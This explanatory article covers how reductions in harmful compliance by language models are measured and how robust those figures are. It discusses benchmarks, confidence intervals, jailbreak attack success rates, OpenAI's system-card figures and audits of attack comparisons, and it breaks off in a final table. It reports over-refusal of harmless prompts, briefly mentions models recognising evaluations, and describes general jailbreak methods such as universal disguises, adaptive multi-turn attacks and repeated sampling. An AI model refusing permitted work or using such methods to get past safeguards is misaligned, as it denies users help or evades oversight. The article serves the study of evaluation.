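# Measured reductions in harmful compliance and the robustness of AI models

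## How a fall in harmful compliance is measured

The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, set rules on what those models should not help with, such as making a nerve agent or breaking into a stranger's bank account. *Harmful compliance* means giving real help with such a request. Developers test for it before releasing a model and publish the results in a document called a *system card*. Outside researchers also run their own tests. The main result is often that the new model, or the old model with a new safeguard, complies with fewer harmful requests than before.

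To measure a fall in harmful compliance, researchers give two models the same harmful requests, count how often each complies, and subtract one count from the other. It is harder to infer how the models would respond to untested requests, especially *jailbreaks*, which are inputs designed to make a model or its safeguards allow what they should block.

### One test from start to finish

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) describe a test of biology questions that they built at the research organisation SecureBio. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and a prompt stayed in only if reviewers agreed on it after three rounds. Of the 542, 398 are requests for things that a model should not give to a general user. Among these, 249 concern narrow topics tied to catastrophic biological harm, and 149 concern dual-use research, meaning legitimate work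 that someone could turn to harm. The other 144 prompts are harmless, and a model should answer them. The test is a *fixed evaluation* because the team chose the prompts in advance and they do not change in response to the model under test.

The team then gave every prompt to each of 52 models ten times, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may refuse a request one time and fulfil it the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on four small open models under 20 sampling settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different verdicts under different settings. Verdicts varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm. For one of the models, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from all 20 samples 92.5% of the time. Some of this noise averages out over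 several hundred prompts, but a gap of a point or two between two models may still be due to chance.

A *judge*, which can be a person, a classifier or a language model, then decides whether each answer was harmful. Marshall and colleagues automatically counted a reply as a refusal if it was blocked by the provider's *safety classifier*, a separate system that screens inputs or outputs and can block the main model's answer. Three small language models voted on whether each remaining reply contained the specific substance of what the user asked for. If it did, it counted as harmful compliance, even with warnings and disclaimers. A reply that was generic or answered a related question counted as a refusal. The three judges agreed on about 96% of the answers, though they could still have made the same mistakes. They did not check whether the biology was accurate or usable, so the test counts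 some answers that would fail in a laboratory, which a definition of harmful compliance as real help would exclude.

The last step is to calculate the model's *refusal rate*, the share of requests that it declines to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused 28.1% of the 398 hazardous prompts. The later Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%, the highest figure of all 52 models. The share of prompts answered therefore fell from 71.9% to 3.6%. Marshall and colleagues label the 96.4% "compliance", meaning compliance with the benchmark's policy rather than with the request. They attribute the weak scores of some Claude models to Anthropic concentrating its strongest protections in its most capable models. The fall may therefore be due as much to a decision about which products get which safeguards as to any change in how the model itself behaves.

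BioTIER is based on SecureBio's policy, so a developer that openly allows some of the dual-use questions would lose points for following its own rules. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that, for this reason, shared test sets should include only content that most, if not all, developers consider harmful.

The result also depends on when the test is run. On 2 July 2026, only weeks after the first runs, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four leading models with the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen by 28 percentage points, GPT-5.5's had dropped by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's had not changed. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals now came from a service-level block, whereas none had before, so Google had probably added or tightened a classifier. A comparison between an old model and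 a new one is therefore a comparison between two products as they were on the days they were tested. If a developer takes the old model's figure from its launch, some of the reported fall may have happened before the new model came out.

### Refusals, safe answers and successful attacks

Papers on attacks usually report an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of either attempts or test requests in which an attack obtains harmful compliance. The two rates can differ greatly. An attacker who needs ten tries to succeed on each of 100 requests has an ASR of 10% per attempt and 100% per request.

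ASR can also differ from 100% minus the refusal rate. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) defines it as one minus the share of safe responses and reports refusals separately. On plain harmful requests, with no attack, Pangu-Embedded-7B-Think refused 86.2% of the time but gave safe responses only 75.0% of the time. Its failure rate is therefore 25% by the paper's definition, but 13.8% if only non-refusals count as failures. Presumably some replies declined the request and then supplied unsafe material anyway, or the judge classified them that way. Qwen-7B-Chat had a small gap in the other direction, with 100% safe responses and 99.4% refusals, which is possible because a model can give a harmless response without refusing.

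A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would get a perfect score on all of these measures, with a refusal rate of 100% and an ASR of zero. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call this a "safe-but-useless" model. A test using only harmful requests cannot distinguish it from a model with good judgement, so a decent test also includes harmless requests and counts how often the model declines them, which is called *over-refusal*. *XSTest*, a standard set for this purpose, pairs harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, such as one about stabbing a balloon, with unsafe lookalikes. It is described on AIMS's *XSTest* page, in a Stanford University catalogue of benchmarks.

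Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a larger share of BioTIER's hazardous prompts than any other model, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. The harmless prompts it refused were concentrated in topics that SecureBio had deliberately placed close to the boundary between harmless and hazardous, so the 76.3% is not an estimate of how often it would answer ordinary biology students. Still, part of its gain on the hazardous prompts came with refusals of legitimate ones.

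SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows models after release. In its runs between early October and early November, Claude Opus 5.5 steadily refused about 99% of hazardous prompts, while the share of harmless prompts it answered rose from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% on 5 November. The refusal rate alone would not have shown that the model became much more useful to biologists that week. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both kinds of figure for Beam, a model from November 2026, which refused 62.9% of prompts on the catastrophic topics and 67.3% on the dual-use ones, and answered 97.2% of harmless prompts. Whether that is better or worse than Opus 5.5's profile depends on how one weighs a dangerous answer against a lost legitimate one, which measurement can't settle.

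A model can refuse more harmful prompts without becoming much worse at answering harmless ones. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rose by 28 points, its results on harmless prompts changed by at most about 2 points.

### What a fall from 10% to 2% amounts to

Take an invented test with round numbers. Someone puts 200 harmful prompts to two models, one answer each. The old model complies with 20 of them (10%) and the new one with 4 (2%). There are three honest ways to report this:

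- harmful compliance fell by 8 percentage points (10 − 2);
- harmful compliance fell by 80% in relative terms, since (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.8;
- "safe" answers rose from 90% to 98%.

All three figures describe the same 16 prompts. The relative figure leaves out the starting level, so a fall from 50% to 10% and a fall from 1% to 0.2% are both 80% reductions. The "safe answers" figure makes the change look modest, because 98 is only about 9% more than 90. The 80% figure is most useful if the same people keep asking the same sorts of things, because harmful answers then fall to a fifth of what they were. The remaining 2% matters more if the worry is an attacker who needs just one harmful answer.

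Then there is chance. The 200 prompts are a sample of all the prompts that the testers might have written, and another 200 would have given a slightly different count. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range from a procedure that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. Beyer and colleagues treat each prompt as a coin flip with an unknown chance of harmful compliance. A common formula for the interval under that model is Wilson's. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of prompts and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

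(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson interval is 6.6% to 14.9% for 20 out of 200, and 0.8% to 5.0% for 4 out of 200. The ranges do not overlap, so the new model almost certainly does better on prompts of this kind, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the data are consistent with a drop of about 3 to 13 percentage points, or a relative reduction of about 43% to 93%. A press release that reported only the point estimate of 80% would leave out this wide range.

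Beyer and colleagues found that common test sets hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts. In their example, 75 successes out of 150 give a range of 41.7% to 58.3% for the true success rate. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out failures. *Membrane* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, notes that if a guard admits none of 320 harmful prompts, the upper bound on its true admission rate is still 1.2%. With 200 prompts, the bound would be 1.9%.

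These confidence intervals cover only the error from randomly sampling prompts *of the same kind*. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which documents an industry consortium's safety test, lists evaluator mistakes and varying responses to the same prompt as further sources of error. It also acknowledges that its prompts are artificial single messages, not recordings from real malicious or vulnerable users. Such a mismatch between test inputs and the inputs a model later receives is called *distribution shift*. Confidence intervals do not widen to account for it, however large it is.

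### Averages and worst cases

Write *h(x)* for the chance that a model gives harmful help in reply to input *x*. A test with *n* prompts estimates an average:

(h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ)) / n.

An attacker can rewrite his request, disguise it, or spread it over a long conversation, and keep whatever works, so he cares about the *largest* value of *h(x)* among the inputs he can reach, not this average. Suppose a model declines all 200 test prompts as written, but answers every one of them when the attacker applies a single reusable disguise. The test would still report 0% harmful compliance. A disguise that works on most harmful requests in a domain is called a *universal jailbreak*.

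An average refusal rate can hide a weak spot even when no one uses a jailbreak. On BioTIER, the four models with the highest refusal rates on hazardous prompts, all Claude models, each refused more than 94% of them. Yet 42% to 45% of the prompts they wrongly answered came from a single theme, whose subject Marshall and colleagues withheld for safety. Some of the four answered up to 83% of the prompts in that theme, and most of the 52 models tested answered all of them.

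The worst input depends on which inputs are allowed. A *threat model* defines these by stating what attackers want, what they know, what they can access and what resources they have. For example, the attacker might be a stranger with an ordinary paid account who wants working instructions for a chemical weapon, knows that a classifier screens the replies, cannot access the model's internals, and has 40 hours. *Robustness* means keeping harmful compliance low across all the inputs that the threat model allows. The term means very little without a threat model, because a model can resist this stranger but fail immediately against someone who can retrain it.

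Older research on image recognition defined the problem more precisely. Rando and colleagues recount that a typical threat model let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and a classifier was robust if no such change could fool it. Researchers could search that space automatically and find very strong attacks, yet they still haven't solved the problem after a decade. For language models, the space of inputs has no natural boundary, "harmful" has no formal definition, and people still find stronger attacks by hand than automatic searches do. Testers can't try every input, so the best attack they have found gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

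This is why it matters whether an attack can change during the test. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises in response to the particular model or defence. A fixed evaluation can include attacks that are not adaptive. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* page describes a bank of 995 prompts from conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, which Stanford researchers later replayed to 81 models. The original attackers could try something else after seeing the model's replies, but the replayed prompts stay the same however the new model responds. AIMS now marks the set as saturated.

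Averages are still useful, because most people who type something dangerous are not attackers. A person in distress who asks a sincere question is not searching for wording that breaks the model, and for such users the average over realistic prompts is the right thing to measure. Rando and colleagues also acknowledge that some researchers think several layers of defence may provide enough security by making failure less likely.

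The trouble starts when people read a fall in the average as a gain in robustness. That reading can involve three extrapolations, and each could fail while the others hold:

- **To stronger attackers.** The prompts in a test reflect whatever time and skill went into them. A person with more of either, and with feedback from the target, may get through where those prompts did not.
- **To more capable systems.** A better model can write better attacks. The model under attack may also be more capable than its predecessor, which changes how it handles a disguised request, how much a single lapse gives away, and possibly whether it recognises that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*).
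- **To different prompts.** Even with no attacker, users write in other languages and at other lengths, and they seldom phrase things the way a benchmark author does.

### Two current scoreboards

Two public comparisons from late 2026 deal with these problems in different ways. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December and explains it in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines five evaluations, four of them adapted from public ones. The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which avoids much of the disagreement over whose rules should apply.

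The score is a mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. If, for example, refusals had two thirds of the weight in an ordinary weighted average, a program that refuses everything would score 67, compared with 100 if only refusals of harmful requests counted. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones would score about 92. A rise in the score could come from fewer harmful answers, fewer needless refusals or both, so it does not by itself show that harmful compliance has fallen.

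Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include. It runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers, because a motivated person could do the same. That seems like the right way to test what such a person would encounter, but it means that a gap between a closed and an open model on this index may come from the classifier rather than the model's training.

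The security company Gray Swan puts attacks at the centre. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how well safeguards hold when jailbreaks, in one message or over several, seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, and it draws its attacks from public contests. Its unit is the chance of a break within one attempt, so lower is better, and an attacker who can try again has better odds than the figure suggests. The tracker gave these scores for three models from November 2026:

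| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are still averages, though over much harder inputs than BioTIER's direct questions. Gray Swan also ran an open contest from 16 to 27 November in which people attacked about two dozen models live and could change their approach at any time. They sent 5.7 million messages and got 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8% per attempt. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About one in four participants (1,179 of 4,508) broke at least one model.

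## OpenAI's percentage reductions on sensitive prompts, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has published percentage reductions since it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In its technical report on that model, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content was 82% lower than GPT-3.5's, its predecessor in ChatGPT. On sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, GPT-4 followed the company's policies 29% more often.

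For these comparisons, OpenAI used a challenging set of prompts and measured the "incorrect behavior rate", the share of prompts on which a model did not follow the policy. Helping with a disallowed prompt counts as incorrect. For a sensitive prompt, incorrect behavior may be a careless answer or, presumably, a needless refusal. The 82% reduction is relative, so it does not give the share of disallowed requests that GPT-4 still answered.

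OpenAI also gave one pair of absolute rates. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of text openings for testing whether a model produces abusive language, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

Users posted working jailbreaks within days of GPT-4's release. Academic researchers later wrote jailbreak prompts that raised the probability of toxic text to almost 100% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had reported a rate under 1% for GPT-4 without jailbreak prompts. The researchers did not measure toxicity in exactly the same way as OpenAI, but that cannot explain such a large gap.

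### The October 2025 report

The best-documented of OpenAI's percentages concern people in distress, most of whom aren't trying to get around the model's safeguards. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) covers conversations in which a user shows signs of psychosis or mania, talks about suicide or self-harm, or seems to be growing emotionally dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, on 3 October with help from more than 170 clinicians. It estimated that the new version fell short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often.

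"Fell short" covers harmful compliance, such as giving instructions for self-harm, but also agreeing with someone's delusion or encouraging a lonely user to prefer the chatbot to other people. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad answers in each area, and used them both to train the model and to grade it.

The evidence came from estimates of real ChatGPT use, automated tests on difficult conversations, and ratings by clinicians. The comparisons do not all have the same starting point:

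| Area | Fall in real use, against GPT-5 of August 2025 | Undesired answers in the automated test, August GPT-5 → October GPT-5 | Fall found by clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 73% → 8% | 39% (677 responses) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% → 9% | 52% (630 responses) |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 3% | 42% (507 responses) |

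GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT before GPT-5.

To estimate how often ChatGPT goes wrong in practice, OpenAI first has to find the relevant conversations, which are rare. It estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so 0.15% would be more than 1.5 million people.

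Messages showing signs of psychosis or mania are hard to count because they are rare. If 100 in a million messages show these signs, a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one ordinary message in a thousand would find 99 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and that small changes in method can change the results a lot.

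OpenAI did not publish the rates behind the reductions. For self-harm, it attributes the reduction to the new model and additional safeguards, and it had also begun routing some sensitive conversations to safer models. The self-harm figure therefore describes ChatGPT as a product, which is what matters to its users, but it doesn't show how much the model itself improved.

**Difficult conversations.** In automated tests with more than 1,000 conversations per area, undesired answers fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. Some of this may be due to how OpenAI chose the conversations. It built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

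Testing a new model on conversations where the old one failed can show an improvement where there is none. Suppose two equally good models each give a bad answer in 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. If the new model is tested on 1,000 conversations in which the old one failed, it will fail in about 100 of them, and the test will show a 90% reduction even though neither model is better. OpenAI's sets were less lopsided than this, since the August model passed 27% of the mental health cases. But selecting cases this way still inflates the measured reduction, as does grading the August model against guides that OpenAI was still refining.

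The tests for mental health and emotional reliance were new with this launch, while OpenAI already had tests for self-harm, so the biggest gains came on the newest tests. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would OpenAI having done more earlier work on suicide and having less left to fix. I find the estimates from real use more persuasive on whether ordinary users got better answers, because they do not depend on a collection of old failures.

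**Clinicians' ratings.** Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones than from GPT-4o. Any two of them reached the same verdict on a response 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and a standard correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Take *pₒ* = 74%. If each clinician judged half of the responses undesirable, *pₑ* would be 50% and κ would be 0.48. If each judged a fifth undesirable, *pₑ* would be 68% and κ only 0.19. OpenAI itself calls the reliability "fair". Random disagreement tends to blur a difference between two models rather than create one, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the improvement. It does mean that "undesired" has no sharp edge, even for specialists.

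The addendum also reports tests in which OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests from four groups: non-violent crime, violence, sexual content, and a group combining abuse, disinformation and hate. The August model gave safe answers 92.6% to 96.7% of the time, depending on the group, and the October model did so 95.7% to 98.1% of the time. Failures therefore fell by roughly a third to just under a half, less than the headline reductions of 65% to 80%. None of the four groups was about mental health or self-harm, so these results do not show whether the new behaviour in those conversations persists under jailbreaks.

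In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For the October report, it built a set of long conversations selected for their likelihood of failure, and estimated that its latest models stayed above 95% reliability on them. In a 2026 post about risks that build up over many messages, OpenAI still described recognising those risks as "a difficult, long-term challenge".

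### A test with the opposite result

Thirteen days before OpenAI's report, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, published a comparison in which GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o. Its researchers sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that GPT-5 produced harmful content in 63 responses (53%) and GPT-4o in 52 (43%). The Center also found that GPT-5 was more likely to continue risky conversations.

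The difference is 11 responses. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the 95% range for the true difference runs from GPT-5 being about 3 percentage points better to about 22 points worse. A prompt-by-prompt comparison could narrow that range. So the test is modest evidence that GPT-5 was worse, and much stronger evidence that both models often gave answers the Center considered harmful.

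OpenAI and the Center could both be right, because they mostly made different comparisons. For its figures on real use and its automated tests, OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-5. If the August version was worse than GPT-4o on these subjects, part of the October reduction only made up for that decline. The Center published 11 days after the update, so it probably tested an earlier version. The clinicians, however, compared the October version with GPT-4o and found 52% fewer undesired answers on self-harm.

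The prompts also covered different topics. Only OpenAI's included psychosis and emotional reliance, and only the Center's included eating disorders and substance abuse. Both covered suicide and self-harm, which Landymore, in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, lists among the subjects on which GPT-5 did especially badly, so the choice of topics can't fully explain the different results.

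OpenAI's two October documents do not mention the Center's test. According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), the Center attributes its result to GPT-5's new "safe-completion" mechanism, which it says prevents unsafe answers less effectively than the older practice of refusing.

### Safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 refused the one that sounded suspicious and fully answered the one with neutral wording, even though the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

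Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each answer, one grader scores safety (*s*) and another scores helpfulness (*h*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

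r = h · s.

With invented scores, a dangerous answer that does everything the user asked gets 1 × 0 = 0. A flat refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a useful overview without the dangerous details 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. But a very helpful answer with a minor violation could get 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, well above the flat refusal. The training therefore pushes the model towards the safe overview, but if the model can't produce one, it may score higher with a minor violation than with a refusal.

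The experiments fit that reading reasonably well. Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on openly malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

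GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, had a safety score 9 percentage points higher than o3's on requests with unclear intent and 10 points higher on malicious ones. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Those verdicts came from automated judges, most of which applied OpenAI's own policy. To check them, Yuan and colleagues had people who hadn't seen the policy rate answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. These raters judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the matched refusal model's. For GPT-5 Thinking and o3 the figures were 90% and 85%. These ratings are evidence against the Center's claim that safe completions protect users less well in general. But the paper's main tests covered illicit activity, erotic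 content, hate and sensitive information, not self-harm, so they don't show whether the claim holds for the subjects the Center tested.

The change also invalidates comparisons with older refusal rates. Alongside the new training, OpenAI changed its policy on illicit activity. The old rule was to refuse requests that sought, or closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a broad overview of well-known methods used by car thieves is now acceptable.

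If an old model refuses a question about car theft and a new one gives a general overview of how cars are stolen, a test of refusals would record a fall from 100% to 0%. A judge applying OpenAI's new policy would record no change, since both answers are safe under that policy. A stricter judge, who counts any information about stealing cars as harmful, would record a rise in harmful compliance from 0% to 100%. Different standards may also partly explain why OpenAI and the Center reached different results, since a partial answer about self-harm that includes warnings could pass one standard and fail the other.

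OpenAI's percentages also cannot be combined into an overall reduction, because the 2023 and 2025 figures have different prompts, baselines and definitions of failure. For example, an 82% reduction leaves 18% of the original failures, and a further 65% reduction would leave about 6%, but this does not show that failures have fallen 94% since GPT-3.5.

As with GPT-4, GPT-5 was jailbroken soon after its release on 7 August 2025. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* describes successful attacks by several groups of researchers.

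### The October 2026 update

By 2026 OpenAI had changed its tests considerably. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, published on 7 October 2026, includes tests with difficult prompts, jailbreaks spread over several messages, and mental health conversations with simulated adversarial users. Sol is the version for most paying ChatGPT users, and Luna is for free users and those on the cheapest plan. OpenAI published a newer card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, on 17 November 2026.

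The difficult prompts continue the 2025 approach. In its card for GPT-5.6, the previous generation, OpenAI explained that it had moved to them because models were nearing the top of its older standard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the larger model released in September, describes the current method. The prompts represent challenging examples from real use and are again built around cases that existing models handled badly. OpenAI runs them without the safeguards used in ChatGPT and reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's answer and actions do not break OpenAI's policies.

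Replacing a test when models get too good at it is sensible, but it resets the baseline. Each new test is built from prompts that earlier models failed, so the previous model scores low and its successor has room for another large improvement. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies, judges and prompts change. It reruns older models for its comparisons, which solves part of the problem.

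Judges can also produce misleading scores. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI traced one of its scores to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, though its policies allow such translations. OpenAI also estimated failure rates there on conversations broadly representative of ordinary use.

For biological and chemical risks, the October gains were smaller in percentage points but still substantial. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, 鲍's article about the card on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 0.980 on prompts about severe threats, compared with 0.954 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On dual-use prompts, it scored 0.971, compared with 0.945. Failures therefore fell by about 57% on severe-threat prompts, from 4.6% to 2.0%, and by about 47% on dual-use prompts, from 5.5% to 2.9%. In cybersecurity, the new models scored about the same as GPT-5.6.

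The jailbreak tests have changed more since 2025. According to the Astra card, OpenAI still has a fixed set of prompts, written by attacker models that it told to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI points out that those earlier models naturally do badly on this set. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to generate training data, which helps show whether the model has learned more than the patterns of a single attacker.

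In the multi-turn test, the attackers adapt. They read the model's answers and change their strategy over the conversation. OpenAI then allows a budget of *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in every one. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the model's success rate would be

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Gray Swan's tracker gave GPT-6.2 Sol an attack success rate of 3.3% per attempt on biological weapons. If attempts were independent, a model with that rate would have a 97% chance of resisting one attempt, a 71% chance of resisting ten and a 19% chance of resisting fifty. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker can learn from failures and some requests are easier to unlock than others, but a single-attempt score is still a poor guide to what a patient attacker can get.

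GPT-6 Sol and Luna reportedly both did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget tested. This result is more informative about robustness than anything in the October 2025 report, although the attackers were OpenAI's own and had only the budgets it gave them. The test also leaves out the classifiers that protect the model in ChatGPT, so someone attacking the product would face further obstacles.

The mental health tests have changed in a similar way. OpenAI introduced tests with simulated users before launching GPT-5.3 Instant. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it describes them as dynamic evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Unlike in a fixed test, a poor early answer can make the rest of the conversation worse. This brings the tests closer to the long-conversation problem that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025, though how close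 depends on whether the simulated users behave like real people in distress.

The October update also includes results on MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and released in September. OpenAI created it because most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies, while people also talk to ChatGPT about everyday stress, difficult relationships and people they are worried about.

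## Audits of attack success rates and of the judges behind them

OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards, and the same caution applies to published attack success rates (ASRs). Researchers use these rates to rank models, attacks and defences, often across papers with different set-ups. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), an audit from Microsoft, works out when such comparisons support conclusions about safety and finds that several well-known ones do not.

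### When two rates measure the same thing

An ASR comes from one particular set of prompts, but researchers use it to estimate something broader, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability, α. To define α, they need a threat model with three parts:

- a success criterion *s*, which gives the correct verdict on any answer, as an ideal expert would;
- a distribution *D* of harmful requests, which sets out what attackers might ask for and how often;
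- conditions *C*, which cover what the attacker knows, can access and can spend.

They also need a rule for combining attempts. If the attacker gets one answer per request, α is the probability that this answer meets the criterion *s*, for a request drawn at random from *D*. If the attacker gets *K* answers per request, α is the probability that at least one of them meets *s*.

In a real test, a finite list of prompts stands in for *D*, and a fallible judge stands in for *s*. A comparison of two ASRs is sound if the two αs are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and each ASR measures its own α well (*measurement validity*). When comparing the safety of two models, the simplest way to get coherence is to change only the model and keep the criterion, the requests, the conditions and the rule for combining attempts the same.

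Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a drug trial. Nobody would judge two treatments by comparing three-year survival under one with two-year survival under the other. A larger sample would narrow the confidence intervals but wouldn't make the two quantities comparable.

Even an identical test doesn't measure the same thing in two models if the developer trained the newer one on the test's prompts.

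Their main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, compared with 31% for an established attack called GCG. GCG adds a string of characters to the request and refines it by automated search. Huang and colleagues ran 500 steps of that search and then judged a single answer per request. Their own method left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. For each request, they generated 8 answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and judged the one that a scoring model picked as most promising.

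The 31% estimates how often one answer succeeds, while the 89% estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 does. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The published figures therefore don't show which attack is stronger. A fairer comparison would have let GCG count a success from any of 392 strings from its search.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 answers at every setting. A single answer succeeded about 20% of the time at all settings except those with the most random wording. The chance that at least one of the 49 answers succeeded, however, rose with randomness. Most of the new attack's apparent strength therefore came from generating many answers to the same request.

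A larger study by Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request and compared them with plain requests tried once. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat the same plain requests 50 times each, with very random sampling, 83% of the requests worked at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a new attack should at least have to beat repeating the plain request.

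The prompts can also undermine validity. In Chu and colleagues' study, models with no jailbreak applied were counted as failing on 31% to 52% of the 160 supposedly harmful requests, some of which were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. A model that started refusing all ten would get a better safety score, mostly because it had become less helpful.

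*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much known jailbreaks raise the share of unsafe answers. The average rise across eight open models was 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in the benchmark's 2025 version. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this drop as a gain in robustness, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges had all changed. For the three smaller models, the average rise was still about 21 points.

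### What repeated attempts do to a reduction

As with OpenAI's attempt budgets, a model resists *k* independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ if each succeeds with probability *p*. The attacker's chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A safeguard that cuts *p* from 0.1% to 0.01% has removed 90% of successful attempts. Its effect on a persistent attacker depends on how long he keeps trying:

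| Success rate per attempt | Success within 1,000 attempts | Success within 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
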